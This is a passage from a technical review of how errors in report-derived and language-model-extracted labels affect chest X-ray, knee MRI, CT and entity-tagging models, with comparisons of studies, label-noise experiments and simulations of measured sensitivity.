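*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed recent comparison. Two consultant radiologists labeled 650 frontal chest X-rays from Cambridge as negative, uncertain or positive for each finding, without seeing the report or the patient's history. A senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The same two consultants separately labeled the 650 reports without seeing the images, with "not mentioned" as a fourth option.

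Of 794 positive image labels, 469 (59%) were negative in the reports. Of 618 positive report labels, 245 (40%) were negative on the images. These counts treated uncertain values as a separate category and unmentioned findings as negative. One consultant found atelectasis recorded as present in 58 reports, recorded as absent in two and not mentioned in 590, so almost all the negatives for atelectasis came from reports that didn't mention it.

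The 59% probably overstates the share of abnormalities that the reports omitted. Fytas and colleagues describe the total of 794 as covering 12 findings, but their detailed counts add up to 794 only if 121 X-rays labeled "no finding" are included. The consultants rarely gave that label to a report, so most of these normal X-rays count as disagreements. Without them, the reports were negative for 52% to 54% of the abnormalities seen on the images, and the 40% figure hardly changes.

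Uncertain values were about three times as common in the image labels (248) as in the report labels (80), so their treatment matters. Fytas and colleagues measured agreement with a version of kappa in which a mismatch between "uncertain" and "positive" counts a quarter as much as one between "negative" and "positive". They also calculated a pessimistic kappa, which counts uncertain values as disagreements, and an optimistic one, which counts them as agreements. When they scored image models, they dropped the uncertain labels.

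| Finding | Kappa between the two image readings | Kappa between the two report readings | Kappa between image and report labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.23–0.25 |
| Consolidation | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.22–0.24 |
| Lung opacity | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.40–0.43 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.54–0.56 |

The consultants agreed well on what the reports meant but much less on what the images showed. For atelectasis, the first consultant found 44 cases on the images and the second found 165. The final image labels have the same counts as the second consultant's, so the senior radiologist seems to have adopted that reading throughout. By these labels, 75% of the atelectasis cases on the images were not positive in the reports. If the senior radiologist had sided with the first consultant, the image labels would have included fewer atelectasis cases than the reports.

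For consolidation, by contrast, most disagreements were cases labeled positive from the report but not from the images. These cases made up 63% of the positive report labels. Radiologists often rely on the patient's history to distinguish consolidation from other kinds of opacity, so an image reader without the history may choose the broader label.

The choice of reference labels also changed how image models ranked. The model that ranked first for consolidation against the image labels ranked 13th against the report labels, but the rankings for pleural effusion were nearly the same. The readers' labels also depended on which section of the report they read. In 735 reports from MIMIC-CXR, they found an enlarged heart in 188 findings sections but only 101 impressions.

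### Enlarged hearts that the report left out

*Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* includes a smaller study of omission alone. Radiologists rated findings on 332 chest X-rays from CheXpert on a five-point scale from "definitely absent" to "definitely present". Four took part, but the analysis included only the two who contributed more than five ratings. These radiologists could see clinical notes and other views of the chest, unlike the image readers in the Stanford and Cambridge comparisons.

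| Finding | Seen by a reader but not mentioned in the report | Silent reports in which a reader saw the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 14 of 32 (43.8%) | 14 of 195 (7.2%) |
| Atelectasis | 21 of 55 (38.2%) | 21 of 213 (9.9%) |
| Pleural effusion | 16 of 142 (11.3%) | 16 of 81 (19.8%) |

A finding counted as present if either reader called it definitely or probably present. This rule raises the omission rate because it includes faint findings that only one reader suspected, which reports are most likely to leave out. The sample also had only 32 enlarged hearts, so the true omission rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 61%.

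The last column shows why so many pipelines record an unmentioned finding as absent. Although the reports omitted almost half of the enlarged hearts, in 93% of the reports that didn't mention one, the heart was not enlarged by this standard. Jiang and colleagues likewise found that "unmentioned" overlaps heavily with "negative". The high share for pleural effusion is partly due to the sampling, which deliberately included many patients with effusions.

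### Treating silence as unknown

Positive-unlabeled learning is a family of methods for data in which some cases are labeled positive and the rest are unlabeled. Applied to reports, these methods treat a finding as positive if the report mentions it and as unknown if it doesn't. Training must then account for the mix of true negatives and hidden positives among the unlabeled cases.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 X-rays show an enlarged heart, and the reports mention 60 of them. The other 940 contain 40 hidden positives and 900 true negatives. Ordinary training would penalize the network for recognizing the 40. The corrected method first scores all 1,000 X-rays as if they were negative. It then estimates how much of that penalty came from the 100 positives, using the 60 known ones as a sample, and subtracts it. What remains is an estimate of the penalty for the 900 true negatives. The full loss is

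α*A* + (*B* − α*C*)

where α is the prevalence, here 0.1. *A* is the average penalty on the mentioned positives when their label is 1, *C* is the average penalty on the same cases when their label is 0, and *B* is the average penalty on all X-rays when every label is 0.

If the network gives every enlarged heart a probability of 0.9 and every normal one 0.1, then *A* is 0.105, *C* is 2.303 and *B* is 0.325. The loss is 0.0105 + (0.325 − 0.230), or about 0.105, the same as if all 1,000 labels had been correct.

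*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes an older method that includes each unlabeled case in training twice, once as a positive and once as a negative, with each copy weighted by the estimated probability of its label. If a report doesn't mention an enlarged heart but the patient has an estimated 30% chance of having one, the case would count as 0.3 of a positive and 0.7 of a negative.

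Both methods require an estimate of how many silent cases are positive. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization* estimates this by training a classifier to distinguish mentioned cases from silent ones, then comparing the share of each group that scores above a high cutoff, where nearly every case should be a true positive. If 50% of the mentioned cases but only 5% of the silent ones score above the cutoff, about 10% of the silent cases are probably positive.

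This reasoning requires that the omitted cases look like the mentioned ones. The paper tests the correction on models that write radiology reports. When the researchers deleted up to 30% of the positive mentions at random, the corrected model's sensitivity stayed at 0.76 to 0.77, while the uncorrected model's fell steadily. For real omissions, however, a statistical test on the 500 CheXpert test studies showed that images with an omitted enlarged heart differed from those with a reported one, and the correction recovered no more of the omitted enlarged hearts than training without it. The test detected no such difference for atelectasis and effusion.

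The method therefore failed on the finding with the highest omission rate. It also assumes that every positive mention is correct, so it does not address cases where the report is positive but the image readers disagree.

### Knee MRI: report labels, an image model and a mixture

In *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels*, Kooklan (2026) compares omissions with other kinds of disagreement. The data come from a 2026 competition run by the Radiological Society of North America, with 4,407 knee MRI studies and reports in at least nine languages. For 58 of the studies, two specialist radiologists and an adjudicator had labeled 12 findings.

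Kooklan compared three sources of labels with the expert labels. The first was Claude Opus 4.5, which read every report, gave each finding a probability and recorded whether the report stated it, denied it or didn't mention it. The second was an image model trained on those labels, which estimated probabilities from the scans. The third was the average of the two models' probabilities. The middle columns show what the reports contained when the experts considered a finding present.

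| Finding | Expert positives | Report: present / absent / silent | AUC, report labels | AUC, image model | AUC, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anterior cruciate ligament tear | 24 | 23 / 1 / 0 | 0.996 | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| Medial collateral ligament tear | 9 | 7 / 2 / 0 | 0.992 | 0.846 | 0.975 |
| Medial meniscus tear | 26 | 24 / 1 / 1 | 0.955 | 0.934 | 0.968 |
| Lateral meniscus tear | 23 | 19 / 3 / 1 | 0.875 | 0.852 | 0.929 |
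| Medial osteoarthritis | 15 | 11 / 4 / 0 | 0.905 | 0.947 | 0.952 |
| Lateral osteoarthritis | 11 | 5 / 5 / 1 | 0.847 | 0.857 | 0.858 |
| Osteoarthritis behind the kneecap | 21 | 10 / 6 / 5 | 0.945 | 0.809 | 0.915 |
| Effusion (fluid in the joint) | 35 | 18 / 13 / 4 | 0.820 | 0.957 | 0.928 |
| Synovitis (inflamed joint lining) | 27 | 11 / 2 / 14 | 0.783 | 0.840 | 0.857 |
| Baker's cyst (behind the knee) | 12 | 8 / 3 / 1 | 0.831 | 0.913 | 0.895 |
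| Bone bruise | 19 | 17 / 1 / 1 | 0.865 | 0.947 | 0.921 |
| Fracture | 18 | 13 / 3 / 2 | 0.890 | 0.932 | 0.935 |
| Average | | | 0.892 | 0.896 | 0.927 |

On average, the report labels and the image model were equally close to the expert readings, but they did well on different findings. The report labels were nearly perfect for torn ligaments, which are often the reason for the scan. The image model was better on effusion, bone bruises, cysts and synovitis. The mixture beat the report labels by 0.035 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.052) and the image model by 0.032 (0.013 to 0.051).

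The image model's advantage was only weakly linked to how rarely reports mention a finding, with a rank correlation of 0.54 across the 12 findings (*p* = 0.08). A stronger link would be expected if omission were the main problem. Effusion is the clearest exception. Reports mention it 88% of the time, but the image model had its largest advantage there because the reports for 13 of the 35 effusions that the experts saw stated that there was none. A healthy knee contains a little fluid, and Kooklan suggests that radiologists report an effusion only when they judge the amount to be more than normal, a threshold that varies between readers.

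Kooklan's counts suggest that treating unmentioned findings as unknown would address only 30 of the 118 disagreements between the reports and the experts. Across the 12 findings, the reports didn't mention a finding the experts saw in 30 cases, ruled out one they saw in 44, and stated one they did not see in another 44. When Kooklan replaced the report label with the image model's answer only where the report didn't mention the finding, the average AUC was 0.886, slightly below that of the report labels alone. Some of the other disagreements may be the language model's mistakes. It marked a bone bruise as present in 15 of the 39 studies where the experts saw none, possibly because it labeled descriptions of swollen bone marrow as bruises, but Kooklan didn't check the report texts.

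The reports stated osteoarthritis behind the kneecap in only 10 of 21 positive cases. The AUC is still 0.945 because the language model gave the 11 missed cases a median probability of 0.18, compared with 0.07 for the negative cases. A pipeline that stored only yes or no would lose this difference and miss about half of the positive cases.

All of these figures are rough because they come from only 58 expert-read studies. The number of positives per finding ranged from 9 to 35, and Kooklan puts the standard error of an AUC near 0.85 at 0.04 to 0.08. Many of the gaps for single findings could therefore be due to chance, although the mixture's advantage in the average across findings is better supported. Kooklan also used the same 58 studies to compare many variants. The competition released only the final expert labels, so nobody can compare the disagreement between reports and experts with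 the disagreement among experts. It is also unclear whether the experts saw the reports. If they did, the near-perfect scores for ligament tears are less impressive.

The better labels didn't clearly produce a better model. Kooklan trained the same network separately on the report labels and on the mixture. On the competition's hidden test set, the network scored 0.877 with the report labels and 0.872 with the mixture, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The mixture had scored higher in cross-validation (0.876 against 0.857), but the two runs used different versions of the code, and information about the held-out studies may have leaked in through the image model.

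Testing a model against reports can also reward it for matching local reporting habits. Kooklan shifted a model's scores toward the rate at which reports from each manufacturer's scanners stated a finding. This adjustment captured those habits, and agreement with the reports rose by 0.003 while agreement with the experts barely changed.

### Whether the report is the better reference

In all of these comparisons, the report can instead be treated as the standard and the later image reading as the source of error. The radiologist who wrote the report usually had the patient's history, earlier images and other views. Someone who later labels a single X-ray often has none of these. In one case that Jain and colleagues reviewed, the report described "decreased pulmonary edema", but the image readers saw no edema. The original radiologist could compare the X-ray with an earlier one and recognize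 the remaining edema. Comparisons with earlier images help explain why 65 effusions and 49 cases of edema were positive in the reports and negative on the images.

Image readings serve as the reference, but experts can also disagree on them, as the two Cambridge consultants did on atelectasis. In *RadRef* (2026), two radiologists counted omissions in pairs of reports on the same X-rays, one written by a radiologist and one by an AI model. They agreed only moderately on which report had left out more (rank correlation 0.39).

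The objection is much stronger for findings that the report adds than for those it leaves out. A patient's history can help a radiologist recognize a faint pneumonia. It can also give the radiologist a reason not to mention an enlarged heart, even though the heart is enlarged. In the study with 32 enlarged hearts, readers who had clinical notes and other views still saw 14 that the reports did not mention. More context also doesn't guarantee a correct report. Jain and colleagues warn that a history can bias a radiologist toward a diagnosis, and one report in their review had missed an effusion.

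Fytas and colleagues argue that the better reference depends on what is being tested. They favor image labels for testing what a model can detect on the X-ray alone, and report labels for testing whether it matches a radiologist's informed interpretation. A later CT scan or a confirmed diagnosis could settle some of the disagreements, but none of these studies used either systematically.

A language model may label studies better from the images and report together than from either alone. Of the eight top-ten teams in the knee competition that published their methods, seven had a language model look at the training images as well as the reports. According to Kooklan, adding the images raised the second-placed team's agreement with the expert readings of the 58 studies from 0.899 to 0.942. The AUC for effusion rose from 0.806 to 0.975, but the report alone remained better for osteoarthritis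 behind the kneecap.

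## Training experiments: how label errors show up in the trained model

Kooklan's knee MRI experiment suggested that better labels don't always produce a better model. To find out how much the labels affect a model, researchers train the same network several times on the same images or texts and change only the labels. They then test each version on labels that experts made independently.

Each condition rules out another explanation for a difference in scores. If the network's design or the training documents also change, either could cause the difference. If the test labels come from one of the labelers in the comparison, the network trained on that labeler's output is marked correct when it repeats the labeler's mistakes. Two training runs on identical labels also give slightly different scores, so each version should be trained more than once. Few published experiments meet all these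 conditions.

Most radiology studies, including the one by Kreutzer and colleagues, have no network trained on expert readings of the same cases, because experts have rarely read enough images to train one. Researchers usually compare labelers with one another instead. These comparisons show which labels are better, but not how much harm the remaining errors do.

### Three labelers and one network

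*Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) compared three labelers on Stanford's CheXpert collection. The rule-based CheXpert labeler and CheXbert extract labels from what the radiologist wrote. VisualCheXbert reads the same reports, but its developers trained it to predict an image model's output for the X-ray, so it can mark a finding that the radiologist left out.

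The team trained a standard image network, DenseNet-121, on each set of labels and tested it on the 500 studies that radiologists had labeled from the images. With VisualCheXbert's labels, the average AUC, weighted by how common each finding was, reached 0.87 (95% interval 0.86 to 0.89). The best networks trained on labels from CheXbert and the CheXpert labeler both scored 0.83, even though CheXbert reads reports more accurately. Omissions in the reports probably did more harm in this collection than the labelers' reading errors.

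The table compares VisualCheXbert with the CheXpert labeler, whose uncertain labels are counted as negative. F1 measures how well the labels match the image readings, and AUC measures the performance of networks trained on those labels.

| Finding | F1, CheXpert labels | F1, VisualCheXbert labels | AUC, CheXpert network | AUC, VisualCheXbert network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
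| Enlarged heart | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Edema | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Lung opacity | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Support devices | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| No finding | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Weighted average | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

Atelectasis and enlarged cardiomediastinum account for the whole gain. On the other six labels, both networks have an average AUC of about 0.88. For an enlarged heart, the labels' F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.62, but the network's AUC rose by only 0.01. The theory section predicts this pattern when missed cases look much like the ones the labeler caught.

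Labels can also score higher while the network trained on them gets worse. When Jain and colleagues counted the CheXpert labeler's uncertain values for enlarged cardiomediastinum as positive, the F1 of the labels rose from 0.10 to 0.20, but the AUC of the network fell from 0.69 to 0.30, which is worse than guessing. They don't explain the reversal. Perhaps radiologists tend to mention possible enlargement on X-rays where the later readers saw none.

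### Language-model labels for chest X-rays

*Enhancing chest X-ray datasets with privacy-preserving large language models* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Mukherjee and Summers, 2024) adds a language model to the comparison. Its labeler, MAPLEZ, prompts SOLAR-0-70b, an open-weight language model, with a series of short questions about each finding. It records whether the finding is present, how probable the radiologist considered it, where it is and how severe it is.

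The team labeled the MIMIC-CXR reports with MAPLEZ and three older labelers, trained a network on each set, and tested the networks on four collections that radiologists had labeled from the images. The weighted average AUC was 0.899 for the CheXpert labeler, 0.905 for another rule-based program, 0.912 for CheXbert and 0.923 for MAPLEZ. The largest improvement over CheXbert was on a collection labeled for pneumonia, where the AUC rose from 0.799 to 0.842.

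Much of MAPLEZ's lead came from how it used the labels. Its network trained on probabilities instead of zeros and ones, and it also learned to predict where each finding was. It ignored findings that a report called "stable" without saying whether they were present, since only an earlier report could settle that. Removing all these changes and the synonyms in the prompt lowered the AUC to 0.915, only 0.003 above CheXbert's. The "stable" labels carried little information, and ignoring them instead of giving them a probability of 50% raised the AUC by 0.005 on its own.

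For pneumothorax, the network trained on labels from the less accurate labeler performed slightly better. On 24,709 X-rays that radiologists had checked for pneumothorax, CheXbert's labels had an F1 of 0.782 and MAPLEZ's had 0.756. The networks' AUCs were 0.937 for CheXbert and 0.940 for MAPLEZ. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues suggest that MAPLEZ's mistakes may have fallen on borderline cases, or that the extra information about location and probability made up for them. A simpler possible explanation is that the labelers may have ranked differently on the training reports, which came from a different hospital than the reports used for the F1 scores.

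A network that another team trained on radiologists' own readings reached 0.943 on pneumothorax. The training images were different, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that using labels from reports need not reduce performance much on a finding that radiologists usually write down.

### Adding errors on purpose

Researchers can control the amount of label error by corrupting labels themselves. Raghaw, Dar and colleagues (2026) did this in *CliQ-RRG* with a system that writes chest X-ray reports as questions and answers. During training, the system learns to represent images and reports similarly if they have the same findings, and differently if they don't. The researchers corrupted 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels that decided which images and reports matched, and kept everything else the same.

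| Corrupted labels | F1 of the system's disease classifier | RadGraph-F1 of the final answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.505 | 0.325 |
| 10% | 0.481 | 0.314 |
| 20% | 0.446 | 0.291 |
| 30% | 0.402 | 0.256 |

RadGraph-F1 measures how well the findings in the generated text, and the relations between them, match those in the radiologist's report. Both scores fell faster as the noise increased. The first 10% of corrupted labels lowered the classifier's score by 0.024, and the last 10% lowered it by 0.044.

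The experiment is weak evidence of what the same error rates would do elsewhere. Raghaw and colleagues used the corrupted labels only to decide which images and reports matched, and trained the classifier on uncorrupted CheXbert labels. Corrupting those as well might have done more damage. They also scored the classifier against CheXbert's labels, so it got credit for repeating CheXbert's mistakes. They don't say how they chose which labels to corrupt.

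If the test flipped labels at random, it may understate the harm of real errors, because random errors partly cancel out, unlike a mistake that a labeler makes consistently. It may also overstate the harm, because random flips can add far more false positives than a real labeler would. Suppose 50 of 1,000 X-rays show a finding. Flipping 20% of all labels at random leaves 40 correct positive labels and adds 190 false ones, so 83% of the positive labels are wrong. Few real labelers produce false positives at that rate. GPT-5.4's specificity of 98.8% in the CT-RATE audit would mean about 11 false positives among the 950 X-rays without the finding. Random flips also affect the clearest cases as often as the doubtful ones, whereas a good labeler makes more of its mistakes on ambiguous reports.

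*GreenRFM* includes a test of this difference. Its developers trained a network on Merlin, a collection of abdominal CT scans with labels for 30 findings, and ordinarily left uncertain or missing labels out of the training. With no added noise, the AUC was 0.856. They then corrupted the labels in several ways:

| Change to the training labels | AUC |
|---|---|
| Every uncertain label becomes negative | 0.828 |
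| Every uncertain label becomes positive | 0.785 |
| Every uncertain label becomes positive or negative at random | 0.770 |
| 40% of the definite labels flipped | 0.529 |
| All definite labels flipped | 0.135 |

Wrong guesses about doubtful cases harmed the trained model far less than flipping definite labels did. The tests probably changed different numbers of labels, so the effect sizes are not directly comparable.

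In theory, symmetric label noise below 50% does not change the ideal ranking, but with 40% of labels flipped, the network did little better than guessing. At that rate, Zhu and colleagues' relative signal strength falls to 0.2, and their bounds imply that a network would need about 25 times as many labels for the same accuracy. When every definite label was wrong, the network learned to separate the classes well but scored them in reverse, so reversing its scores would raise the AUC from 0.135 to 0.865.

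### When language-model labels are the main training signal

*GreenRFM* also compares a language model's labels with curated ones, using the same image network trained once on each set. Doubao, a Chinese commercial model, labeled the Merlin reports, and the curated labels were the official ones. The AUC was 0.874 with Doubao's labels and 0.858 with the official ones. This suggests that Doubao's labels did no visible harm, but the paper reports no confidence interval for the difference, so they may not be better.

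An audit of 565 labels, with extra examples of the rarer label values, suggests why. A radiologist reread excerpts from the reports behind the labels and disagreed with only three of the findings that Doubao had marked as definitely present. Doubao's main error was marking findings as uncertain when the radiologist considered them present, which happened 82 times. In some of these cases, the report named a kidney cyst, which appears as a dark lesion on the scan, but Doubao didn't mark the dark lesion as present. Training ignored uncertain labels, so these errors removed examples instead of teaching the network something false. But if the labeler always marks the same kind of case as uncertain, the network will have no positive examples of it.

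The developers then switched to Claude Opus 4.7 and added six rules based on Doubao's mistakes. Kappa for the three-way labels rose from 0.546 to 0.844, though they measured this on the same excerpts they had used to develop the rules. They did not train a network on the improved labels, so the benefit for the image model is unknown.

In a separate experiment on CT-RATE chest scans, a system that learned only to match scans with their reports had an AUC of 0.806. First training the image network on extracted labels raised the AUC to 0.838, and using the labels in two further places raised it to 0.848. The labels therefore contain a useful signal, but the test labels were the released CT-RATE labels, which also came from reports and are unreliable for lymphadenopathy.

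The same problem affects the paper's strongest result for local training. A network trained on Merlin had an AUC of 0.705 on abdominal scans from a hospital in Anhui, China, and further training on that hospital's scans and extracted labels raised it to 0.821. Adapting the network only to differences in the images raised the AUC to 0.714, and refitting only its final layer to the local labels raised it to 0.768. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from learning what local radiologists report. Reporting habits can differ widely. Chinese radiologists who reread CT-RATE cases labeled positive for hiatal hernia would have reported the hernia in only 33.9% of them. A network adapted to a hospital's labels may agree better with its doctors, but it can also learn to omit findings they habitually leave out.

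### Text models that inherit their labeler's mistakes

The clearest evidence that label errors carry over into the trained model comes from entity taggers, small text models that find and classify names in a document. A tagger might mark "Geneva" as a place or "aspirin" as a chemical. A language model can do this too, but it is slower and more expensive, so developers often have it label a few thousand sentences and then train a tagger on those labels.

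In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) compared taggers trained on a language model's labels with taggers trained on human labels, using four collections of news, web, encyclopedia and biomedical text. They tested both kinds of tagger, and the language model itself, on human-labeled text. In *Distilling Large Language Models for Efficient Clinical Information Extraction*, Vedula, Gupta and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for medical text, with labels from one or more language models. The table gives F1 scores on a 100-point scale.

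| Text and entities | Labeler itself | Tagger trained on its labels | Tagger trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes, 18 kinds of entity | 66.2 | 65.5 | 82.0 |
| NoiseBench, news | 83.5 | 84.4 | 94.8 |
| BC5CDR, diseases and chemicals | 74.2 | 71.2 | 85.4 |
| Wikigold, encyclopedia articles | 73.4 | 70.3 | 79.7 |
| Diseases in research abstracts (Vedula and colleagues) | 82 | 84 | 89 |
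| Medications in discharge summaries (Vedula and colleagues) | 84 | 87 | 91 |
| Symptoms in cancer notes (Vedula and colleagues) | 73 | 68 | not tested |

On the first four collections, the tagger scored within about 3 points of the labeler. The same tagger scored 9 to 17 points higher when trained on human labels, so the labels, not the tagger's ability, limited its score. This fits the theory section's point that a text model can copy its labeler's rules directly.

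Some errors averaged out. For medications, the labelers found 79% of the words that people had marked. The tagger trained on their labels found 85%, and the one trained on human labels found 93%. For symptoms, the tagger found fewer of the words than its labelers did, 59% compared with 69%.

The taggers in the medical comparison differed in their training text as well as their labels. Those trained on language-model labels learned from 2,096 documents of several kinds, while those trained on human labels learned from smaller collections that closely resembled the test text. The human labels also contained many errors. Two medical students reviewed a sample of the cases where the best tagger had marked a word that the reference labels had not. They agreed with the tagger in 63% of the medication cases, 73% of the disease cases and 82% of the symptom cases. A tagger trained on human labels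 can learn to make the same omissions, which the test then counts as correct. This may explain part of its lead over the taggers trained on language-model labels.

### What a shared mistake shows

Merdjanovska and colleagues also had the language model label the test text directly and compared its errors with those of the tagger trained on its labels. Of the names that the tagger missed, 78.9% were at places where the language model had also made an error. The share was 81.1% for names with the wrong boundaries, such as marking "York" instead of "New York", 63.4% for text that the tagger marked as a name when it wasn't one, and 55.1% for names given the wrong type.

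Some names are hard for any model, so these figures don't prove that the tagger learned the mistakes from its labels. Suppose a labeler and its tagger each miss 200 of 1,000 names, and 158 of them are the same. If the misses were independent, they would share about 40. But a tagger trained on perfect labels might miss 100 names, including 60 of the labeler's 200, because those names are rare or ambiguous. Only overlap beyond that tagger's would be evidence that the mistakes came from the labels. Merdjanovska and colleagues don't report the overlap for a tagger trained on human labels, so their figures aren't enough to calculate the inherited share.

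The scores in the table give a rough idea of how much of the tagger's error comes from its training labels. If error is measured as the distance from a perfect F1, human labels would remove about half of it on OntoNotes and BC5CDR, two-thirds on NoiseBench and a third on Wikigold. Mistakes that disappear with better labels can't be due to difficulty alone. Together with the overlap, this makes it likely that the tagger inherited a substantial share of its errors from the labels, especially missed names and wrong boundaries. Language models may make these two errors consistently because a short prompt doesn't explain each collection's conventions about what counts as a name and where it ends. A wrong type was more often the tagger's own mistake.

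### Ignoring suspect labels during training

Merdjanovska and colleagues tried to stop the tagger from learning the mistakes, without using any human labels. After a short period of ordinary training, their method compares the tagger's prediction for each word with the label and keeps the word in the training loss if they agree. For the words where they disagree, it fits two curves to the tagger's confidence scores, one for labels that are probably right and one for labels that are probably wrong. It then drops the words that fall on the probably-wrong side of a cutoff, which it updates three times during training.

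The method works better when it targets one type of error. One version considers only words that the labeler left unmarked but the tagger predicts are part of a name, which catches missed names. Another considers only words that the labeler marked. A version that treated all disputed words alike lowered the average F1 on BC5CDR from 69.6 to 64.4. Most words in a text are not names, so confidence scores follow different patterns for marked and unmarked words, and a single cutoff works poorly for both.

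The best version for each collection raised the average F1 of a small tagger by 0.8 to 2.0 points. The largest gain on any one set of labels was 4.6 points, from 60.2 to 64.8. These gains closed only 5% to 12% of the gap between the language model's labels and human ones. They are also slightly overstated, because the best version was known only after testing. On OntoNotes, the version for marked words lowered the score by 2.1 points. In 9 of 12 sets of labels, the best version targeted the most common error, but a developer needs some human labels to identify that error.

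The human labels in NoiseBench make it possible to identify every wrong label. Dropping all the wrong labels let a tagger do almost as well as one trained on clean data. Dropping each one only while the tagger predicted a different label helped less, because the tagger had already learned to predict some of the wrong labels. No method that relies on a mismatch between label and prediction can find those, and they are the labels most likely to cause inherited errors.

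### Rare subtypes and patient groups

An average score can hide a failure on a small group of cases, a problem Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro (2019) named hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A label such as "fracture" covers several kinds of injury that the dataset doesn't distinguish, and a network may do well on most of them and badly on one. In the datasets they examined, the weak groups tended to be rare, poorly labeled, hard to see or tied to a misleading clue. For example, doctors insert a chest drain to treat a pneumothorax, so a network may learn to recognize the drain and miss patients who have not yet had treatment.

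*The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023) tests the effect of labeling errors by changing 25% of the positive labels in one group of patients to negative. For each combination of dataset and patient group, the researchers trained ten networks on these labels and ten on the original ones, then tested all of them on clean labels. The mislabeled group had no statistically significant loss of accuracy when a network could distinguish the groups from the images with an AUC below 0.9. Above 0.9, the loss increased with the AUC, while the other group was largely unharmed.

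The formula from the theory section explains the result. Suppose the two groups are the same size and the disease is equally common in both. If the network can't distinguish the groups, it learns from a mixture in which 12.5% of positive labels are missing, and its scores for everyone shrink to 0.875 of their true value. An image then needs a true probability of at least 0.57 to reach a score of 0.5. If the network can distinguish the groups, scores in the affected group shrink to 0.75 of their true value and an image from that group needs a probability of 0.67, so more of its patients go undetected. This also supports the earlier inference that a misread phrase does the most harm when it is linked to something visible in the image.

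A language model could introduce label errors that affect some patient groups more than others if it reads some reports less accurately. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) gives the example of reports in different languages. In its experiments with simulated errors in breast density labels for mammograms, the size of the affected group and how easily the network could recognize it both influenced what the network learned. The results for each group also depended on whether the researchers chose the decision threshold using correctly labeled images, which a hospital with only extracted labels can't do reliably.

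No study appears to have tested whether a language-model labeler's own errors on a subgroup carry over to an image model trained on its labels. The experiments on patient groups used artificial errors, and the comparisons of real labelers reported results averaged over all cases of a finding. To test this directly, researchers could measure how often the labeler misses, for example, healed and fresh fractures, train one network on its labels and another on expert readings of the same images, and compare how many fractures of each kind the two networks detect.

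Such a test would require experts to read many X-rays because the groups of interest are small. It takes around 40 examples of healed fractures to distinguish a network that detects 90% of them from one that detects 60%. If healed fractures appear on 1% of X-rays, experts would have to read about 4,000 randomly chosen X-rays to find that many. Searching the reports for the word "healed" would reduce the reading, but it would miss the fractures that radiologists did not mention.

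Hospital databases rarely record such subtypes. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures don't always correspond to the patient information available to developers. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) tests algorithms that group images without predefined categories, and measures a model's performance in each group. The algorithms revealed consistent performance gaps on both synthetic and real medical images. But this approach still needs correct labels for the test images, because extracted labels can hide errors that the model learned from its training labels.

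## Simulations of testing a model against extracted labels

Hospitals also use extracted labels to test image models, because the labels are cheap and cover every patient with a report. Radiology Business' *How Radiology Partners is using large language models to monitor AI deployment* describes how one US radiology practice does this. Walter Wiggins, the practice's director of clinical AI, says that language models extract findings from reports so that the practice can compare them with an image model's output before and after the model goes into use. Extracted findings can also serve as training data.

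When extracted labels are the reference for testing an image model, every disagreement counts against the model, even when the labeler is wrong. Chavoshi and colleagues simulated the consequences in a June 2025 preprint, which was published in a journal in 2026. In a simulation, the truth about every case is known, so researchers can compare a model's measured score with its true score.

### A perfect model that scores 69%

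Chavoshi and colleagues generated 10,000 synthetic cases at prevalences from 10% to 90%. They varied the labeler's sensitivity and specificity separately between 90% and 100%, and gave the simulated diagnostic models true sensitivities and specificities in the same range.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 cases have the finding, a prevalence of 10%, and the labeler catches all 1,000 but has a specificity of 95%. It then marks 450 of the other 9,000 cases as positive, for a total of 1,450 positive labels. A perfect model flags only the 1,000 real cases, so against these labels it seems to have missed 450. Its measured sensitivity is 1,000/1,450, or 69%. If the labeler's specificity is 90%, there are 900 false positives and the perfect model's measured sensitivity is 1,000/1,900, or 53%.

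The preprint's abstract mistakenly gives the 53% figure for a specificity of 95%. At that specificity, a perfect model would score 67% even if the labeler's sensitivity were at its lowest simulated value, 90%.

A perfect model's measured sensitivity equals the positive predictive value of the labels, the share of positive labels that are right. This share depends heavily on prevalence, because when a finding is rare, the labeler has many more negative cases to get wrong. The table gives the measured sensitivity of a perfect model when the labeler catches every real case. The 1% column extends the calculation below the prevalence range that Chavoshi and colleagues simulated.

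| Labeler's specificity | 1% prevalence | 10% prevalence | 30% prevalence | 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | 92% | 98% | 99% |
| 98% | 34% | 85% | 96% | 98% |
| 95% | 17% | 69% | 90% | 95% |
| 90% | 9% | 53% | 81% | 91% |

Even a very good labeler can make a model's sensitivity for rare findings look too low. In the CT-RATE audit, GPT-5.4 had an average specificity of 98.8%. At that specificity, a perfect model would have a measured sensitivity of about 77% for a finding as rare as fracture in the Stanford reports (3.9%).

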